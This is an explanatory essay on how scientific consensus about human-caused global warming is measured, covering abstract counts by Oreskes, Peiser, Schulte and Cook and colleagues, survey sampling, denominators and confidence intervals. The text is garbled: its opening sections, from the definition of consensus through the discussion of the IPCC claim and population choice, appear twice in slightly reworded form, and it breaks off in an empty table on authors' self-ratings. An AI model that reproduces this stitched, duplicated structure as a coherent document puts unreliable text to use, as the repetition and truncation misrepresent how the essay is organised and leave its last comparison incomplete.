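# Measuring Scientific Consensus with Literature Reviews and Expert Surveys

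## How agreement among scientists is measured

Scientific consensus is broad agreement among the researchers in a field on a particular statement. Since the early 1990s, pollsters, historians and climate scientists have tried to estimate how broad it is, most often for recent global warming caused by human activity (anthropogenic global warming, or AGW). Some send questionnaires to scientists, while others read published papers and sort them by the position they take. The best-known result, 97%, comes from both a survey published in 2009 and a literature review published in 2013, though the two measured agreement with different statements among different groups. More recently, researchers have surveyed AI specialists about the possibility that AI causes human extinction or harm of comparable scale, and these surveys face the same measurement problems.

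None of these studies requires unanimity. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the mathematical study of opinions, formally defines consensus as everyone holding the same view, but for real societies it accepts enough similarity on some chosen measure. Much of the argument about consensus figures is about the choice of measure.

### Agreement and evidence

A questionnaire measures only what scientists have concluded about a question they study, such as whether the Earth has warmed. The evidence on that question comes from thermometer records, tree rings, ice cores and coral reefs.

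Experts can agree on something false. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, recalls that doctors once prescribed arsenic for stomach ailments and that geophysicists were once confident that continents could not drift. Dissent by itself is no better a guide to the truth. After earth scientists accepted plate tectonics in the late 1960s, Harold Jeffreys, one of Britain's leading geophysicists, rejected it until he died.

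Agreement among scientists is at most indirect evidence about the climate. More direct evidence comes from checking predictions against observations. In 1980, the climatologist Suki Manabe predicted from theory that warming would be strongest near the poles, because melting ice exposes darker ground and water that absorb more sunlight. A 2004 assessment of the Arctic concluded that this had happened. A survey of scientists could not have tested the prediction, but it can show whether people who know about such tests find them convincing.

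### Why researchers count

People measure agreement among scientists because most of them cannot judge the evidence themselves. Oreskes points out that an educated reader in the nineteenth century could follow *The Origin of Species*, but scientists now publish over a million papers a year, written by experts for experts. Specialists learn what their colleagues think from journals, conferences and hallway conversations, while everyone else has to rely on what others tell them.

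One way to gauge agreement among scientists is to read the official statements of scientific organizations. In 2001, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the main international assessment of climate science accurately reflected current thinking in the field. Oreskes thinks such statements are unlikely to stray far from members' opinions, since they go through many rounds of comment and revision, but she allows that they might play down dissent. Researchers can check for this by reviewing the published literature or surveying experts.

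Measuring agreement mattered because organized groups were telling the public that climate scientists were divided. According to the *Consensus Handbook* (2024), a guide to research on the subject, fossil fuel groups, conservative think-tanks and political strategists had been casting doubt on the consensus for over a decade before social scientists began to study it. The Center for Climate Change Communication's *America Misled* (2023) describes a well-funded disinformation campaign by the fossil fuel industry, meant to confuse the public and delay action. Oreskes reports that in 2004 ExxonMobil ran advertisements on the opinion page of the *New York Times*, laid out like newspaper columns, which suggested that climate science was too uncertain to act on.

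Frank Luntz, a pollster who advised the Republican Party, set out this strategy in a memo on the environment around the end of the 1990s. He warned that voters' views on global warming would shift if they came to think the science was settled, and advised politicians to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate". In Frontline's *Frank Luntz*, the transcript of a television interview from November 2006, he confirmed that he had written the passage and maintained that the science had been uncertain at the time. He also said that he would no longer put that paragraph in a document.

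The public perceives less agreement than climate scientists report. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason University, has the newest American figures. In its April 2026 survey of 1,068 adults, 54% said that most scientists think global warming is happening, 25% said that there is a lot of disagreement among scientists, and 19% did not know enough to say. The question did not cover the cause of warming. PERITIA, an EU-funded project on trust in expertise, asked over 12,000 people in six European countries what share of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening, and the average guess was 68%.

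The size of the public's error depends on which consensus study one accepts. PERITIA compared the public's guess of 68% with a figure of 99.9%, while other researchers have compared the public's guesses with 97%.

Many who publicize these figures hope that correcting the misperception will also change people's own beliefs about climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) supports that hope only in part. Its 10,527 participants read either a control text or one of two messages about scientific agreement. The simpler message, that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, shifted people's estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary). It shifted their own beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and had no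 measurable effect on their support for public action.

Some of the people who measure agreement also campaign to publicize it. That's a reason to check carefully how they chose their claims and samples, but not to reject their numbers, because anyone can redo the count.

### Four choices behind every percentage

A study of scientific consensus has to choose the claim on which it measures agreement (the consensus claim), the scientists whose views it counts (the population), the method for finding out what they think (the instrument), and the total used to calculate the percentage who agree (the denominator). Luntz raised the first two issues, though evasively, when he replied "Which scientists? Which science?" to an interviewer who had told him that a majority of scientists accepted global warming.

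The consensus claim is the exact statement on which a study measures agreement. Many of the climate studies took theirs from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses published research. Some of the panel's conclusions concern attribution, the question of how much of the observed warming is due to each cause. In 2001, the panel concluded that most of the warming of the previous 50 years was "likely" due to the increase in greenhouse gases. Its next assessment, IPCC (2007), raised "likely" to "very likely".

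In the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2001), "likely" means a 66–90% chance that a result is true, and "very likely" means a 90–99% chance. The panel's claim about warming therefore includes both how much of it humans caused (most of it) and how sure the panel is. Survey researchers who ask only whether humans caused most of the warming don't measure confidence, so a scientist who is 70% sure may well tick the same box as one who is 99% sure.

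Claims also differ in strength. "Humans caused most of the warming" is a stronger claim than "humans contribute to warming," and a climatologist who puts the human share at a third can consistently reject the stronger claim and accept the weaker one. Even when the claim stays the same, the form of the question can matter. In the Yale and George Mason University survey, 59% of Americans said that global warming is mostly human-caused. The Pew Research Center offered people three statements about the Earth's temperature and asked which came closest to their view; 48% chose the one attributing warming mostly to human activity, according to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026). The samples also differ, so the wording may not explain the whole 11-point gap.

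A study's population is the group whose agreement it tries to measure. It might be everyone with a science degree, the members of a professional society, or only people who publish climate research. In climate studies, agreement tends to rise with specialization (the "expertise gradient"), so a narrower group usually gives a higher figure. The argument for using a narrow group is that its members have read the evidence. But the journals and departments that certify experts could also be screening out dissenters, in which case agreement among those experts would partly reflect the screening. I don't think a percentage can settle whether the narrow group is the better choice.

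## How agreement among scientists is measured

Scientific consensus is broad agreement among the researchers in a field on a particular statement. Since the early 1990s, pollsters, historians and climate scientists have tried to estimate how broad it is, most often for recent global warming caused by human activity, which the papers call anthropogenic global warming (AGW). Some send questionnaires to scientists, while others read published papers and sort them by the position they take. The best-known result, 97%, comes from both a survey published in 2009 and a literature review published in 2013, but the two measured agreement with different statements among different groups. More recently, researchers have surveyed AI specialists about the possibility that AI causes human extinction or harm of comparable scale, and these surveys have the same measurement problems.

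None of these studies requires unanimity. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the mathematical study of opinions, formally defines consensus as everyone holding the same view, but for a real society it requires only that opinions be similar enough on some chosen measure. Much of the disagreement about consensus figures is about the choice of measure.

### Agreement and evidence

Thermometer records, tree rings, ice cores and coral reefs provide evidence about whether the Earth has warmed. A questionnaire measures only what the scientists who study this evidence have concluded, and how far they agree.

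Scientists can agree on something that is false. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, recalls that doctors once prescribed arsenic for stomach ailments and that geophysicists were once confident that continents could not drift. Dissent by itself is no better a guide to the truth. After earth scientists accepted plate tectonics in the late 1960s, Harold Jeffreys, one of Britain's leading geophysicists, kept rejecting it until he died.

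Agreement among scientists is at most indirect evidence about the climate. In 1980 the climatologist Suki Manabe predicted from theory that warming would be strongest near the poles, because melting ice exposes darker ground and water that absorb more sunlight. A 2004 assessment of the Arctic concluded that this had happened. A survey of scientists could not have tested the prediction, but it can show whether people who know about such tests find them convincing.

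### Why researchers count

Researchers measure agreement among scientists because most people cannot judge the evidence themselves. Oreskes points out that an educated reader of the nineteenth century could follow *The Origin of Species*, but scientists now publish over a million papers a year, written for other experts. Specialists learn what their colleagues think from journals, conferences and hallway conversations, while other people have to rely on someone to tell them.

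One way to gauge agreement among scientists is to read the official statements of scientific organizations. The US National Academy of Sciences, for example, reported in 2001 that the main international assessment of climate science accurately reflected current thinking in the field. Oreskes thinks such statements are unlikely to differ much from members' opinions, since they go through many rounds of comment and revision, but she says they might play down dissent. Researchers can check by counting how many papers or scientists support a position.

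The check mattered because organized groups were telling the public that climate scientists were divided. According to the *Consensus Handbook* (2024), fossil fuel groups, conservative think-tanks and political strategists had been casting doubt on the consensus for over a decade before social scientists began to study it. The Center for Climate Change Communication's *America Misled* (2023) describes a well-funded disinformation campaign by the fossil fuel industry to confuse the public and delay action. Oreskes reports that in 2004 ExxonMobil ran advertisements on the opinion page of the *New York Times*, laid out like newspaper columns, which suggested that climate science was too uncertain to act on.

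Around the end of the 1990s, Frank Luntz, a pollster who advised the Republican Party, wrote a memo on the environment. He warned that voters' views on global warming would shift if they came to think the science was settled, and he advised politicians to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate". In a November 2006 television interview, transcribed in Frontline's *Frank Luntz*, he confirmed that he had written the passage. He maintained that the science had been uncertain at the time, but said he would no longer put that paragraph in a document.

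The public perceives less agreement among climate scientists than the scientists report. The newest American figures come from *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a survey of 1,068 adults that climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason University conducted in April 2026. Of these adults, 54% said that most scientists think global warming is happening, 25% said that there is a lot of disagreement among scientists, and 19% did not know enough to say. The question did not cover the cause of warming. PERITIA, a research project on trust in expertise, asked over 12,000 people in six European countries what share of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. The average guess was 68%.

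How far the public's guesses about scientific agreement are from the truth depends partly on which consensus study one accepts. PERITIA compared a guess of 68% with a figure of 99.9%, while other researchers have compared the public's guesses with 97%.

Many who publicize these figures hope that correcting misperceptions of the consensus will also change people's beliefs about climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) supports that hope only in part. Its 10,527 participants read either a control text or one of two messages about scientific agreement. The simpler message, that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, reduced misperceptions of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). It changed participants' own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06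 to 0.10 standard deviations and had no direct effect on their support for public action.

Some of the people who measure agreement also want to publicize it, which is a reason to examine closely how they chose their claims and samples. Their motive alone doesn't justify discarding the numbers, since a critic with the same papers or answers can redo the count.

### Four choices behind every percentage

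Anyone measuring scientific consensus has to choose which scientists to count (the population), which claim to test for agreement (the consensus claim), how to find out what the scientists think (the instrument), and what number to divide by (the denominator). Luntz raised the first two questions when his interviewer said that a majority of scientists accepted global warming and he replied, "Which scientists? Which science?", though his point was about the persuasive force of words.

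The consensus claim is the exact statement on which a study measures agreement. Many of the climate studies took theirs from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body created in 1988 that assesses published research but does none of its own. The panel's assessments cover attribution, the question of how much of the observed warming is due to each cause. In 2001, the panel concluded that most of the warming of the previous 50 years was "likely" due to the increase in greenhouse gases. Its next assessment, IPCC (2007), raised "likely" to "very likely" for the warming since the mid-20th century.

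The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2001) defines "likely" as a 66–90% chance that a result is true and "very likely" as a 90–99% chance. The claim therefore covers both how much of the warming greenhouse gases caused and how sure the panel is. A questionnaire that asks only whether humans caused most of the warming covers the amount but not the confidence, so a scientist who is 70% sure and one who is 99% sure may well give the same answer.

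Claims also differ in strength. A climatologist who attributes a third of global warming to humans would agree that "humans contribute to warming" but reject the stronger claim that "humans caused most of it." The form of the question can matter too. In the Yale and George Mason University survey, 59% of Americans said that global warming is mostly human-caused. When the Pew Research Center asked people which of three statements about the Earth's temperature came closest to their view, 48% picked the one attributing warming mostly to human activity, according to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026). The samples also differ, so the wording may not explain the whole 11-point gap.

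The population is the group whose agreement the study measures. It might be everyone with a science degree, the members of a professional society, or only people who publish climate research. In climate studies, agreement tends to rise with specialization, a pattern known as the expertise gradient, so a narrower group usually gives a higher figure. One reason to use a narrow group is that its members know the evidence, but the journals and departments that certify experts could also be screening out dissenters. Agreement among those experts would then partly reflect the screening, and a percentage alone cannot show whether it does.

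The instrument is the means of finding out what the population thinks, and researchers have used four:

- **Papers.** Researchers search a database of journals and sort what they find. Most of these journals practise peer review: before publication, the editor sends a manuscript to a few other specialists, who look for errors and advise whether to print it. Because reading thousands of papers takes too long, raters usually read only the abstract, the one-paragraph summary at the top. Sorting abstracts under written rules is called abstract coding. A paper that states or implies the consensus claim endorses it, a paper that denies the claim rejects it, and a paper whose abstract does neither is a no-position paper.
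- **Questionnaires.** These put the claim to scientists directly, including those whose papers never mention it. The weak point is the people who don't reply.
- **Signatures.** Petitions and open statements show who is willing to take a side in public. The organizers choose the text, and nobody knows how many people saw it and declined.
- **Citation records.** If a field is split, each camp tends to cite its own papers, and the network of citations falls into clusters. If the split heals, the clusters merge. This can be checked without reading a word of the papers, but it yields no percentage.

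A literature review counts papers rather than people, so a scientist who wrote twenty of the papers is counted twenty times, and one who wrote none is not counted.

That leaves the denominator, the set of papers or people of which a study takes its percentage. Suppose that raters sort 100 abstracts. They find that 30 endorse the claim, 1 rejects it and 69 are silent. All of the following figures are correct:

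| Figure | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 of 100 | Share of all papers that endorse the claim |
| 97% | 30 of 31 | Share that endorse it, among papers that take a position |
| 99% | 99 of 100 | Share of all papers that do not reject it |

A newspaper could report any of these figures as "the consensus". They differ in how they treat the 69 silent papers, and *Opinion dynamics* notes that the definition of consensus becomes ambiguous whenever people can abstain. The figure is 30% if silence counts as doubt and 99% if it counts as acceptance. The 97% figure excludes the silent papers, which is reasonable if their authors hold roughly the same mix of views as the authors who took a position. Oreskes suggests that silence might go with acceptance because experts writing for experts don't restate what everybody in the field already takes for granted. But an abstract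 on how to calibrate a thermometer would probably be silent whatever its authors believed.

Rating mistakes also change the three figures by different amounts. If the raters overlooked two rejections among the silent papers, correcting this would leave the 30% figure unchanged and lower the 99% figure to 97%, but it would lower the 97% figure to 91% (30 of 33), because that figure is based on so few papers.

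### Sampling error, and the errors it leaves out

Researchers can rarely survey a whole population, so they survey a sample. For a random sample, they select people by chance, and each member of the population has a known probability of being chosen. Because selection is random, results will differ slightly between samples from the same population. A 95% confidence interval indicates the size of this variation. It is a range calculated from the sample by a method that, over many repeated samples, would capture the true value about 95% of the time.

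For a share $p$ in a simple random sample of $n$ people, the usual approximation is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In a Yale and George Mason survey of 1,068 Americans, 54% said that most scientists think warming is happening. The margin of error works out to plus or minus 3 points, giving a range of 51% to 57%, and matches the margin the researchers report.

Small groups give wide intervals, and specialists, the subgroups of most interest in consensus research, are often small groups. If the 31 papers discussed earlier, 30 of which were endorsements, are treated as a random sample from a much larger literature, the formula above is unreliable because the share is so close to 100% (it gives an upper limit of 103%). The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives roughly 84% to 99%. With 300 endorsements among 310 papers, the share is the same but the interval narrows to about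 94% to 98%. If the raters had instead coded every paper in the literature, there would be no sampling error, and any doubts would be about their search terms and judgement.

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for differences between scientists who answer a survey and those who don't. If a team invites 1,000 scientists and 200 reply, the response rate, or share of those invited who reply, is 20%. If 180 of the 200 agree with the claim, the team can report 90% agreement with an interval of about 86% to 94%. Yet the true share among the 1,000 would be 18% if all 800 of the others disagreed, and 98% if they all agreed. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 90% figure could still be misleading if scientists who care about the claim, in either direction, were more likely to reply. A larger sample with the same pattern of replies would not show whether they were.

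Surveys of public perception show how misleading a narrow confidence interval can be. Participants in the 27-country experiment underestimated the 97% figure by 12.1 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.8 to 12.4. But these were convenience samples, made up of people the researchers could easily reach online, and 68% of them held a university degree. The researchers warn that the country figures are unlikely to be representative. PERITIA's average guess of 68%, from a different set of countries, is 29 points below the same 97%.

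## The 2004 count of 928 abstracts

In December 2004, Oreskes published a one-page essay in *Science* whose analysis several later researchers repeated or extended. Scientific societies had endorsed the IPCC's conclusion about warming, and she wanted to test whether their statements hid dissent among their members. If many climate scientists disagreed, some should have said so in their papers.

### The search and the six categories

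Oreskes and her assistants searched the database of the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI), which indexed more than 8,500 refereed journals. They began with 1993, the first year for which the database consistently included abstracts, and stopped at 2003. They threw out papers that carried the search phrase as a keyword but were about something else, and read 928 abstracts.

The essay gave the search phrase as "climate change". Science's *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005) corrected this to "global climate change" on 21 January. Benny Peiser, an anthropologist who disputed the essay, reported that the shorter phrase brought up almost 12,000 papers for the same years. His figure comes from a letter to *Science* that a blogger copied in *naomi oreskes her study errata* (2005). By that count, Oreskes had read about 8% of the literature that her uncorrected essay seemed to describe.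 She later explained that she had wanted a neutral phrase, and that some of the 9,000 or more papers she hadn't read were no doubt written by people with dissenting views.

She sorted the abstracts into six categories. The essay gave only the totals, but a chapter she published in 2007 has approximate shares for each category.

| Category | Share of the 928 | How Oreskes counted it |
|---|---|---|
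| Explicit endorsement of the claim | about 20% | Accepts |
| Impacts of climate change | about 50% | Accepts |
| Proposals to limit climate change (mitigation) | about 5% | Accepts |
| Methods of measuring or predicting climate | about 15% | No position |
| Climate of the distant past (paleoclimate) | just under 10% | No position |
| Rejection of the claim | 0% | Rejects |

The first three rows add up to the 75% that she described as accepting the consensus, explicitly or implicitly. Only about 20 of those 75 percentage points come from authors who endorsed the claim outright. The other 55 come from the inference that scientists who study the effects of climate change, or ways to limit it, accept that humans are causing it.

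It is reasonable to assume that mitigation papers accept human-caused warming, because there would be little reason to cut carbon dioxide emissions if they didn't warm the planet. The assumption is weaker for impact papers, since a biologist can study what a warmer climate does to a forest without any view on what warmed it. Oreskes conceded that some impact researchers might think the change was natural, but replied that none of their papers had argued this.

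### The recheck

The team behind the 2013 literature review later searched for the same phrase over the same years and found 932 papers. After removing 38 that had no abstract, were not peer-reviewed or were not about climate, the raters sorted the other 894 on a seven-level scale from explicit endorsement to explicit rejection. They also found no rejections, but judged that only 28% of the abstracts endorsed human-caused warming and that 72% took no position.

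Most of the gap between 75% and 28% probably comes from the impact papers. Without them, Oreskes's accepting group shrinks to about 25% of her sample, close to the stricter raters' 28%. The two sets of categories don't match exactly, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

The 2013 team also asked authors to rate their own papers. Authors rated 71 of the papers in this group, and 69% of those ratings were endorsements. That is close to Oreskes's 75% and suggests that many authors accept the claim in the body of a paper without mentioning it in the abstract. This support is weak, because with 71 papers sampling error alone gives a range of about 58% to 80%, and the authors who replied may not be typical.

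So the 75% is an estimate, possibly a good one, of what authors accept, not a count of what they wrote in their abstracts. The finding of no rejections doesn't depend on the rule about impact papers, and others have reproduced it, including Powell (2012), who applied Oreskes's criteria to her period.

### Which claim nobody rejected

Oreskes described the claim in two ways. In the 2004 essay, she quoted the IPCC's 2001 conclusion that most of the warming of the previous 50 years was likely due to greenhouse gases. In the 2007 chapter, she asked how many papers presented evidence against a much weaker claim, that climate change is occurring and human activities are "at least part of the reason why". Later in 2007, she told a new critic, the surgeon Klaus-Martin Schulte, that her question had been about the IPCC sentence. Schulte (2007) reproduced her statement in an open letter.

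Finding no rejections is more impressive if Oreskes coded against the stronger IPCC sentence, as she said she did.

Oreskes also had no category for doubt. In 1993, Fernau and colleagues wrote that warming from greenhouse gases could not yet be distinguished from natural variability in the historical record. Peiser and Schulte cited the paper against her. But Fernau and colleagues were calling for better measurements to detect the human effect, which is different from denying it. They were also writing eight years before the IPCC published the sentence that Oreskes used as her test. She found no rejections, but she did not measure how many authors were undecided.

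### What zero in 928 allows

Finding no rejections in a sample doesn't show that there are none in the wider literature. Suppose that a share $p$ of all papers reject the claim. The chance that a random sample of 928 contains none of them is $(1-p)^{928}$. Setting that chance at 5% gives the largest rejection rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^{928} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/928} \approx 0.0032$$

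The 95% upper bound on the rejection rate is about 0.3%, or roughly 1 paper in 310. If the true rate were higher, a random sample of this size would contain at least one rejection more than 95% of the time.

It is easy to claim too much from this count, as the climate scientist Eric Steig did at first in *Statistical analysis of consensus*, a post on the blog RealClimate. Steig (2004) put the rate of skeptical papers at significantly less than 0.1%. A reader, James Shearer, pointed out that if exactly 0.1% of papers were skeptical, a sample of 928 would miss them all about 40% of the time. Steig then corrected the figure to 0.3%.

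The bound also depends on which papers are counted. Papers on how to measure rainfall, for example, were unlikely to reject the consensus, so the rejection rate among papers that take a position may be more informative. There are fewer of these papers, so the same calculation gives a looser bound.

| Papers counted | Number | 95% upper bound on rejections |
|---|---|---|
| All the abstracts Oreskes read | 928 | 0.32% |
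| Those she counted as accepting the claim | about 696 | 0.43% |
| Those the 2013 raters counted as endorsing it | about 250 | 1.2% |

The 928 papers were those that matched the phrase "global climate change", but the reasoning so far treats them as a random sample of the climate literature. If skeptical authors tended to avoid that phrase, Oreskes would have missed their papers however many abstracts she read. A comment under Steig's post quotes Roy Spencer, another critic of the essay, who named papers in his office that questioned climate models or estimates of warming. One of the blog's editors replied that those papers didn't include the search phrase. Spencer's examples concerned how well scientists can predict warming, so they may not have counted as rejections anyway.

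If the phrase picked out a fair sample, the bound implies that at most about 39 of the 12,000 papers matching "climate change" were rejections. Peiser predicted that a full search would find hundreds of papers with "serious reservations and outright rejection". If 200 of the 12,000 had been outright rejections, Oreskes should have found about 15. But many of the hundreds Peiser predicted could have expressed only reservations.

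Later and larger searches have found rates above and below 0.3%. Powell counted 24 rejecting papers among 13,950 (0.17%), and Lynas (2021) found 4 skeptical papers in a random sample of 3,000 published since 2012 (0.13%). In the 2013 review, raters classed 78 of 11,944 abstracts (0.7%) as rejecting human-caused warming. That search also included papers on "global warming" and covered more years, so its rate can exceed a bound based only on Oreskes's search phrase and period.

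### Peiser's 34 abstracts

Peiser tried to replicate the count in early 2005. He searched for "global climate change" over the same years and found 1,247 documents, of which 1,117 had abstracts. He used Oreskes's six categories and added two, one for natural factors in climate change and one for papers unrelated to recent change. In his revised letter, which a blogger posted as *The Letter Science Magazine Refused to Print* (2005), he called on *Science* to withdraw her essay.

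His main charge was that 34 abstracts, or 3% of his sample, rejected or questioned the view that humans are the main cause of recent warming. But he had widened Oreskes's category from rejection to rejection or doubt, and he had included documents that she did not treat as articles. The Skeptical Science page *What does Naomi Oreskes' study on consensus show?*, from a website that rebuts climate skeptics, reports that most of the 34 don't reject the consensus and that the rest are editorials or letters.

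The plainest rejection he quoted came from a committee of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, which wrote in 2000 that there was "no discernible human influence on global climate at this time". According to Schulte's letter, Oreskes had pointed out that the committee's article was not peer-reviewed.

Peiser weakened his claims in stages. In May 2005 he wrote to the blogger Brian Schmidt that "a few abstracts" rejected the consensus. He had said publicly that he had analysed the same abstracts as Oreskes, but when Schmidt challenged this, Peiser answered that he didn't know whether his search was wider. Schmidt (2005) printed the whole e-mail in *Peiser cuts off communication over his honesty*. In it, Peiser fairly complains that Oreskes had described her method too briefly for anyone to reconstruct how she reached 928.

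DeSmog's *Deltoid's Tim Lambert Bursts Peiser's Bubble* (2006) reports that by late October 2006 Peiser could point to only one paper that rejected the consensus, and it had not been peer-reviewed. In a reply to the Australian television programme *Media Watch*, he wrote that only a few abstracts explicitly rejected or doubted the consensus, "which is why I have publicly withdrawn this point of my critique". He added that he did not doubt that an overwhelming majority of climatologists attributed the current warming mostly to humans, but called this majority "far from unanimous".

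Skeptical Science overstates this by describing it as a retraction of Peiser's criticism. A reader's comment on the same page quotes more of the reply, in which he still maintained that Oreskes had ignored a few explicit rejections and that only 13 abstracts explicitly endorsed the consensus. *Peiser's anti-global warming list is off to a bad start* (2006) quotes him as still calling her "entire argument" flawed that December.

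He had a better case against the 75%. By his count, 424 abstracts (38%) fell into the three categories that Oreskes treated as accepting the claim, and many of those did not discuss causes. Some were about how plants grow with more carbon dioxide in the air. The 2013 raters, who had no sympathy with his conclusions, got an even lower figure.

The 13 explicit endorsements are harder to believe. Oreskes's 20% would be about 185 papers, and a somewhat different set of documents can't explain a gap that large, so the two must have meant different things by "explicit". Oreskes herself was inconsistent about this. Her 20% is one paper in five, but in her 2007 statement she wrote that "very few papers analyzed said anything explicit at all" about the consensus, which she took as a sign that the basic question was settled.

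Peiser's letter also contains careless arithmetic. His eight categories add up to 1,126 abstracts, nine more than he had, and he described the 424 as less than a third of the data when they were about 38%.

### Schulte's count of later papers

Schulte, an endocrine surgeon in London, said that alarming news about the climate was distressing his patients. He used Oreskes's search phrase to look for papers from January 2004 to mid-February 2007 and found 539. In *Scientific Consensus on Climate Change?* (2008), he reported that 244 of them (45%) endorsed the consensus, 38 explicitly and the rest implicitly, and that 31 (6%) rejected it. The other 264 took no position. Of the 275 that took a position, 89% endorsed the consensus.

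He concluded that scientific opinion had moved significantly away from the consensus, since endorsement had fallen from 75% to 45% and rejection had risen from zero. But he didn't use Oreskes's coding rule, which he objected to in his letter on the grounds that people can insure against a risk without thinking it likely. Endorsement would seem to have risen if one compared his 45% with the 28% that the 2013 raters found for the earlier years. Neither comparison is sound, because different people did the rating under different rules.

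The rise in rejections would matter more if it were real. Schulte named six papers that he thought rejected the consensus outright, and he quoted from each, so readers can check them:

- Leiserowitz studied how Americans perceive the risks of global warming.
- Cao and colleagues wrote about the difficulty of measuring how much carbon the land absorbs.
- Gerhard, in the petroleum geologists' own journal, argued that climate "continues to change naturally" whatever politicians do.
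- Lai and colleagues proposed that processes in the oceans are at the centre of global warming, and described the human role as still under debate.
- Shaviv attributed about 0.47°C of the past century's warming to the sun and cosmic rays, and most of the rest to humans.
- Zhen-Shan and Xian argued that the effect of carbon dioxide might have been greatly exaggerated.

The first two take no position on what caused the warming. The last two are the clearest challenges, though even Shaviv accepts that humans contributed. Depending on how one reads Gerhard and Lai, between two and four of the 539 papers (0.4% to 0.7%) reject the IPCC's claim. The lower figure is just above the bound from Oreskes's count.

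*Energy & Environment* published the paper in 2008 after initially turning it down. Skeptical Science's *Attempts to cast doubt on scientific consensus on climate change* quotes the journal's editor, who in September 2007 called the survey "a bit patchy and nothing new" and confirmed that it would not be published.

When the 2013 team searched almost the same period for the same phrase, they found 529 papers and no explicit rejections. Of the papers they judged to take a position, 97% endorsed human-caused warming. They could not explain why their paper count differed from Schulte's, because he had not described his method in enough detail.

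## The 2013 rating of 11,944 abstracts

Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, sorted 11,944 abstracts by their position on human-caused warming. Of the abstracts that took a position, 97.1% endorsed the claim that humans are causing global warming. As part of this count, the team rechecked the period Oreskes had studied and found no rejections. Richard Tol, an economist at the University of Sussex, disputed the paper's methods in 2014 and again in 2016.

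### Search and rating

In March 2012, the team searched the Web of Science, a database of academic journals, for articles from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change". After an update in May, they had 12,465 papers. They removed 186 that were not peer-reviewed, 288 that were not about the climate itself (studies of public opinion, for example) and 47 that had no abstract. That left 11,944 papers by 29,083 authors. About three-quarters of the records came from the search for "global warming".

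Raters placed each abstract on a seven-level scale:

| Level | Position in the abstract |
|---|---|
| 1 | Explicit: humans are the main cause of recent warming |
| 2 | Explicit: humans cause warming, with no amount given |
| 3 | Implicit: humans cause warming |
| 4 | None, or the human role is uncertain |
| 5 | Implicit: humans have had a minimal effect |
| 6 | Explicit: humans have little or no effect, with no amount given |
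| 7 | Explicit: humans cause less than half of the warming |

The paper gives an example for most levels. The example for level 1 is a statement that twentieth-century warming was "caused mainly by increasing greenhouse gas concentration". The example for level 7 is a statement that the human contribution to carbon dioxide and to the rise in temperature is "negligible in comparison with other sources of carbon dioxide emission". Level 3 requires the most judgment from raters. For example, a remark that storing carbon in soil helps to limit climate change counted as an implicit endorsement.

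A web system showed raters the abstracts in random order, with only the title and text visible. It hid the authors, their institutions, the journal and the date so that nobody could rate a paper by its authors' reputation. Two people rated each abstract without knowing who the other was. At first, 33% of the ratings differed on the level of endorsement. The raters could then compare their reasons, still anonymously, and change or keep their ratings. This reduced the disagreement to 16%, and a third person settled the rest.

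Twelve of the 24 raters did 97.4% of the 23,668 ratings. According to Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*, abstracts appeared on the screen five at a time, and co-author Sarah Green, a chemist, coded about half of the abstracts.

The raters were volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate skeptics. They accepted the claim whose support they were measuring, and blinding does not correct for that. Cook and colleagues acknowledged that the raters' views might have led them to see endorsement in unclear abstracts. Cook and colleagues also suspected that raters had missed some endorsements, because scientists tend to write cautiously and a cautious abstract is easy to rate as neutral.

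### Where 97.1% comes from

| Position | Abstracts | Share of all 11,944 | Share of the 4,014 that took a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse (levels 1–3) | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Reject (levels 5–7) | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Uncertain (part of level 4) | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| No position (rest of level 4) | 7,930 | 66.4% | not counted |

The 97.1% figure is 3,896 divided by 4,014, which excludes the 7,930 abstracts that took no position. Some critics argue that this exclusion overstates the consensus, and others that it understates it. Most of the endorsements (2,910) were implicit, and only 64 were at level 1, the category for explicit statements that humans caused most of the warming. The figure therefore mainly measures agreement that humans cause warming, rather than agreement that they caused most of it.

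The 40 uncertain abstracts are an estimate. The raters had first put all 7,970 abstracts without a clear position into level 4. An early conference poster by Cook and colleagues has that number and a consensus of about 98%. The team then reread a random 1,000 of these abstracts to find any whose authors had called the cause of warming uncertain. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (Tol, 2014) reports that the team found 5 and scaled this up to 40 for the whole group. The later *24 Critical Errors in Tol (2014)* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2014) also describes the number as "an estimated 40".

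The estimate of uncertain abstracts is imprecise because it is based on only five in a sample of 1,000. The Wilson interval runs from 17 to 93 uncertain abstracts among the 7,970, which would put the consensus between 95.8% and 97.6%. The decimal in 97.1% therefore means little, even if every other rating was right.

### What authors made of their own papers

To check the abstract ratings, the team e-mailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers on the same scale, based on the whole paper. The raters had seen only the abstracts. 1,200 authors (14%) replied, and after exclusions the team had self-ratings for 2,142 papers.

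| Position of the same 2,142 papers | Raters, from the abstract | Authors, from the full paper |
|---|---|---|
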